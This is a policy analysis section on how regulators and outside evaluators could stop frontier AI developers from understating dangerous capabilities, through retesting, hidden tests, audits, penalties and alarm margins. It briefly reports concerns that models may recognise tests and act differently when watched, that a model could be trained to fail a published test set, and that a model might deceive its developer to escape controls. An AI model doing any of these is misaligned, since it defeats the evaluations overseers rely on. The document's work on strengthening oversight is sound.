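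## Which countermeasures could carry over to frontier AI

The remedies that worked for cars, banks and factories depended on particular conditions, and AI meets some of them much better than others. For example, a regulator can buy a car and measure its emissions. It can also buy access to a released AI model, but the developer normally keeps private the version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

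### Retesting the released model

The EPA could show that Hyundai's and Kia's road-load figures were wrong because it could get the same cars that customers bought and measure them without the makers' help. Outsiders can test a released AI model's general skills in the same way. If a developer had tested a weaker checkpoint than the one it released, an outsider who ran the same coding test on the released model would probably notice the higher score within days.

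Hazard tests are harder to repeat. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of virology questions but refuses 70% of them, whatever their difficulty. An outsider would measure

0.3 × 80% = 24%

When a model refuses, an outside tester can't see what it would have answered. The result therefore describes the model and its safeguards together, which helps in judging how well the public is protected today. But a capability threshold concerns what the model could do if someone stole it or got around the refusals.

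Developers can give outsiders access to a less restricted version of a model. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, both relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk wants to extend such testing to Google, Meta and several Chinese companies, with rivals testing each model before release. A rival has the skill to find a hidden capability and no wish to make the developer look good. But it might exaggerate a hazard to delay a competitor, and few companies would willingly show competitors an unreleased model.

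A retest also goes out of date faster for AI than for cars, because an EPA certificate covers one design, while a developer can give a model new tools or further training after its release. Illinois has passed a law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model. But the act leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

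### Tests in real use, and tests nobody has seen

Portable instruments caught Volkswagen because its cars polluted whenever they ran. The closest equivalents for AI are incident reports and the developer's records of how people use a model. From 2027 or 2028, depending on the provision, Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. But three of the four kinds of incident in the law involve actual harm, such as a death or injury, and the fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. A report would therefore usually reveal a missed capability only after it had harmed someone.

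Hidden tests look more promising. When IIHS chose at random which side of a car's roof to press, manufacturers had to strengthen both. Similarly, an evaluator with unpublished virology questions could catch a model that a developer had trained to fail a published set. This works only if the evaluator also does the elicitation, since a developer can elicit the model's abilities poorly even on questions it has never seen. The questions may also be usable only once. A model normally runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer may have a copy of every question after the first test unless the two sides agree otherwise.

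Some models may recognise a test even when its content is new. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise tests, but an AI model might learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that the field is losing its ability to evaluate models that think they are being watched, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less worried about today's systems. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that they don't game tasks to pursue goals beyond the task itself.

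There are too few frontier models for statistics to show whether developers are keeping scores below a threshold. Suppose developers publish comparable scores for 12 frontier models in a year, and honest testing would put an average of two of them just below a threshold. If four turn up there, that is twice the expected number, but chance alone would produce four or more about one year in eight. If there were 1,200 models and 400 fell just below the threshold instead of the expected 200, chance could be ruled out. Economists could study bunching among French firms because there were so many of them.

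### Who chooses, pays and punishes

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once researchers assigned them at random, a central fund paid them, and other people repeated some of their tests. Nothing in force for AI in late 2026 combines these features.

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who can punish the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Thorough elicitation and, usually, outside evaluation | Developer | Not fixed; normally the developer | European Commission, under the AI Act |
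| California SB 53 | A published safety framework; no audit | Developer, if it uses one | Developer | State attorney general |
| California SB 813 | State designation of expert verifiers; no duty to hire one | Developer | Developer may pay | Nobody, but the state can suspend the verifier |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 | Whoever wants the audit | Whoever wants the audit | Nobody, but the state can remove the auditor from the register |
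| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Developer | Developer | State attorney general |
| White House accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Developer | Not fixed | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for an outside team | Developer | Varies | Nobody |
| OpenAI's disclosure guidance | A fuller account of outside tests | Developer | Not fixed | Nobody |
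| Proposed industry standards body | Tests before release | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the strongest demands on the tests themselves. Developers that sign it promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation, keep the risk of under-elicitation low and match what realistic attackers could manage. They also promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order its own evaluation and appoint independent experts to run it, which is the only arrangement in the table under which a public authority could choose the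 tester. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law. So far the public checks are less developed than the companies' part, and the report says California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

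Two laws that the governor approved in September 2026 are a start. Under the first, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risks, though the law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). The second creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law, and the state can remove auditors from the register for breaking its rules on independence and refer them to the attorney general (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)).

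Only Illinois makes an audit compulsory. From January 2028, a developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Gujarat's old system, which failed despite its safeguards, limited how long an auditor could work for one plant. The Illinois audit rules have no such limit, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report favorable findings even though the current fee doesn't depend on them.

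The audit is also poorly suited to catching artificially low scores, because it checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the framework and thresholds that the developer sets for itself. If the framework calls for one attempt at each question and the developer made one attempt, the auditor can truthfully confirm compliance. The auditor doesn't have to rerun any tests. The developer then removes trade secrets and security details from the report before publishing it or sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. In Gujarat, the regulator at least received the auditors' reports.

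A state could get closer to the Gujarat reform with tools it already has or is building. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law, so it could raise the fee slightly and pay the auditors itself. California could draw auditors at random from its register. These changes would be cheap because there are few developers. If there were ten, repeating two audits a year would match Gujarat's 20% back-check rate.

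The difficulty is finding enough auditors to draw from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and that AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. A developer could also reasonably object to giving a randomly drawn firm access to its most sensitive systems, so it would be especially important to vet everyone in the pool first.

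Proposals in Washington would mostly let developers choose their own evaluators. One draft bill would have the federal government license auditors, but developers would still hire them. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund and which can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI body with those powers would be considerably stronger than the White House accord that six companies signed in September, which has no sanctions. But the stockbrokers' body works under a government regulator, and a purely private one would depend on its largest members to accept its verdicts.

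### What outside evaluators depend on

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, which removes the main conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed. But METR disclosed in one report that it still has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, because it wants access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing it uses. A central fund could pay for the computing, but only the developer or a law can grant access to the models.

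Outside evaluators can get too little time to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release but got four, and it cut back its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators use, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this happens because the companies "have all the bargaining power". Like a half-hearted test, a hurried one underestimates the model, because capabilities that take time to elicit won't appear.

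Personal ties are also common. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and says some of its staff have close relationships with people at those companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Of the 18 writers and advisers that *Trust but Verify* lists, one has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI.

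Evaluators without conflicts of interest would be hard to find. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. Anyone skilled enough to test a frontier model has probably worked with people who build them. Large consulting firms can draw on other staff but have other conflicts. Anthropic chose Accenture for the field's first embedded evaluation, and Accenture already has a separate business relationship in which it promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. Neither firm mentioned this relationship in its announcement.

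Even a sound evaluation achieves little if the developer can ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and the public record of what followed. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. Of a slightly wider group of 211 findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one led to binding action.

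The 86% overstates how often companies did nothing, because it counts companies that fixed problems quietly as not having responded. OpenAI says that government testers in the US and UK have prompted concrete improvements to its systems. But quiet fixes don't help outsiders know whether a problem remains. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up most were the very dirty ones, where the regulator was likely to act on a bad report. AI evaluators have no regulator that is likely to act on theirs. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that testing could end up as "a checkbox exercise" unless it comes with compulsory repairs and a way to report failures to the right people outside the company.

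### Penalties, floors and gradual duties

A penalty deters shading when it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while even the smallest company under the audit rule takes in about $1.4 million a day. If an obligation would cost $40 million, as in the earlier invented example, a developer would profit from a single violation even if it were certain to be caught, setting aside the damage to its reputation. The European maximum is 3% of revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. That would deter a $40 million evasion if the chance of detection were above about 7%.

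A large fine also requires a clearly defined offence. The Illinois law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that tests weakly but reports the score accurately has made a true statement. To punish weak testing, the state would need a standard for how thoroughly developers must test, like the one the European code begins to set.

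Bank regulators limited what banks could gain from their own modelling by comparing each bank's figure with a standard calculation that the bank couldn't influence. AI has no standard calculation of danger, only crude measures of size. The Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever they score on any test. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total and adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, so splitting the training into stages or the company into parts doesn't help a developer stay below the thresholds. Training a smaller model on a larger model's answers might be a way around the law, because the definition doesn't mention the computation used for the larger model.

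A more direct floor would be based on the model's general ability. If a model's scores in general science predict 70 points on a biology test, a framework could set the floor at, say, 80% of that, or 56, and treat a reported score of 45 as 56. The floor would limit how much a developer could gain from weak testing, but it would also penalize a developer that had removed dangerous knowledge from its training data, just as the floor for banks burdens those whose loans really are safe. A framework could avoid this by letting a developer go below the floor if outsiders with full access confirm the low score.

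Monitoring and access limits can tighten gradually, though a halt can't, and the Illinois law explicitly allows thresholds with several tiers. But gradual duties need a score that is meaningful across its whole range, not just near one threshold, and most frameworks rely on judgement for good reason. The Federal Reserve's move from a pass mark to a buffer also shows a risk of gradual duties, because it gave banks far from the old pass mark a reason to seek a lower figure.

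### Test plans fixed in advance

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn general standards into criteria for assessors. Readers with these disclosures could judge how hard the testers had tried, but not whether the developer had chosen the method after seeing its results.

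A dated plan held outside the company would let others check whether the developer later changed it. The developer could deposit the plan with a public body before the first serious test, under seal if the details are sensitive. Illinois will soon have a channel for this, since large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law's existing rule on changes is weaker because a developer that alters its framework has up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, which is long enough to test and release a model in the meantime.

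Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes the best case against rigid plans. He argues that because the risks are so poorly understood and thorough research could take decades, companies need to try rough commitments, find their flaws and revise them often. A developer locked into a months-old plan might spend its time on saturated tests and miss a danger nobody had thought of when it wrote the plan.

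Both aims seem achievable if revisions apply only to the next model. For the current model, the developer would run at least the planned tests, add any others that seemed useful, and report the verdict under the old plan alongside any verdict under a new one. This takes some extra computing and staff time, and it deliberately removes the developer's freedom to explain away an awkward result.

### Warning lines below the real one

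If danger begins at 60 points, a framework can set its alarm at a lower score. How much lower depends on which errors the alarm is meant to catch. The table assumes a test with a standard error of 3 points and a developer whose weak elicitation sometimes lowers the score by 8 points.

| Alarm set at | Chance of missing a model at 60, fully elicited | Chance of missing a model at 60 that scores 8 points too low | Chance of a false alarm for a model at 50, fully elicited |
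|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | Over 99% | Under 0.1% |
| 55 | 5% | 84% | 5% |
| 47 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 84% |

A margin of 5 points handles random error with little downside. To cover weak elicitation as well, the alarm threshold has to be so low that most models 10 points short of danger trigger it. Signatories to the European code are asked for a margin that allows for under-elicitation, which is sensible, but no single margin can be right for both a developer that tests thoroughly and one that doesn't.

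Lowering the alarm line from 60 to 47 changes the incentive to shade scores. In the cost model's starting case, shading is worthwhile for models up to 15 points above the line, so the change reduces that upper limit from 75 to 62. If shading costs nothing, the lower line helps only because a larger gap is easier to notice.

False alarms are tolerable when responding to one costs little. An alarm could trigger testing by outsiders, who would get a helpful-only version of the model and enough time, and the expensive safeguards could wait until they report. If the developer runs the decisive test itself after an alarm, the arrangement mainly adds a step. People could also start ignoring alarms if they are frequent.

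### Presuming that a model is over the line

Under the usual rule, a developer has no obligations until a test shows that its model has a dangerous capability, so it benefits when tests are weak or missing. A framework could reverse this and treat every new frontier model as over the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have already classified models as over a threshold as a precaution, on similar reasoning, although mostly when the safeguards were ready.

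Since no test can rule out an ability completely, the rule has to say what evidence is enough. It could require outsiders to test to the attacker-based standard described earlier, and disregard any low score that lacks a record of such tests. The developer would then have a reason to want thorough testing. It matters that outsiders run the tests, because the developer might settle for tests that only look thorough.

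The main objection is that the reversed rule would require expensive safeguards on many safe models. Suppose developers release ten models a year, two of them dangerous, and the usual rule catches one of the two. The reversed rule catches both but also catches six of the eight safe ones. At $40 million each, the seven extra sets of safeguards cost $280 million. The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as starting at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Counting only the damage, the safeguards on the second dangerous model would need at least a 28% chance of averting a $1 billion disaster to justify that expense. For a $200 billion disaster, which is nearer to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a 0.14% chance would be enough. The reversed rule therefore makes the most sense for the gravest hazards and very little sense for moderate ones.

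Presuming danger also makes more sense for some duties than for others. If a model is safe, unnecessary filters and monitoring are a nuisance that the developer can undo, but halting its development for months could cost billions and let a company that follows no such rule take the lead. A framework could presume danger when setting safeguards but require positive evidence of danger before a halt.

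Someone also has to decide whether the developer has made its case. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies understand AI best and are free to "throttle their models" if they think the situation is dire. Car regulators know less about engines than manufacturers do, but California and the EPA could refuse to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained its results. Illinois can bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid its fee. The law gives the state no similar power when a developer can't show that its model is safe.
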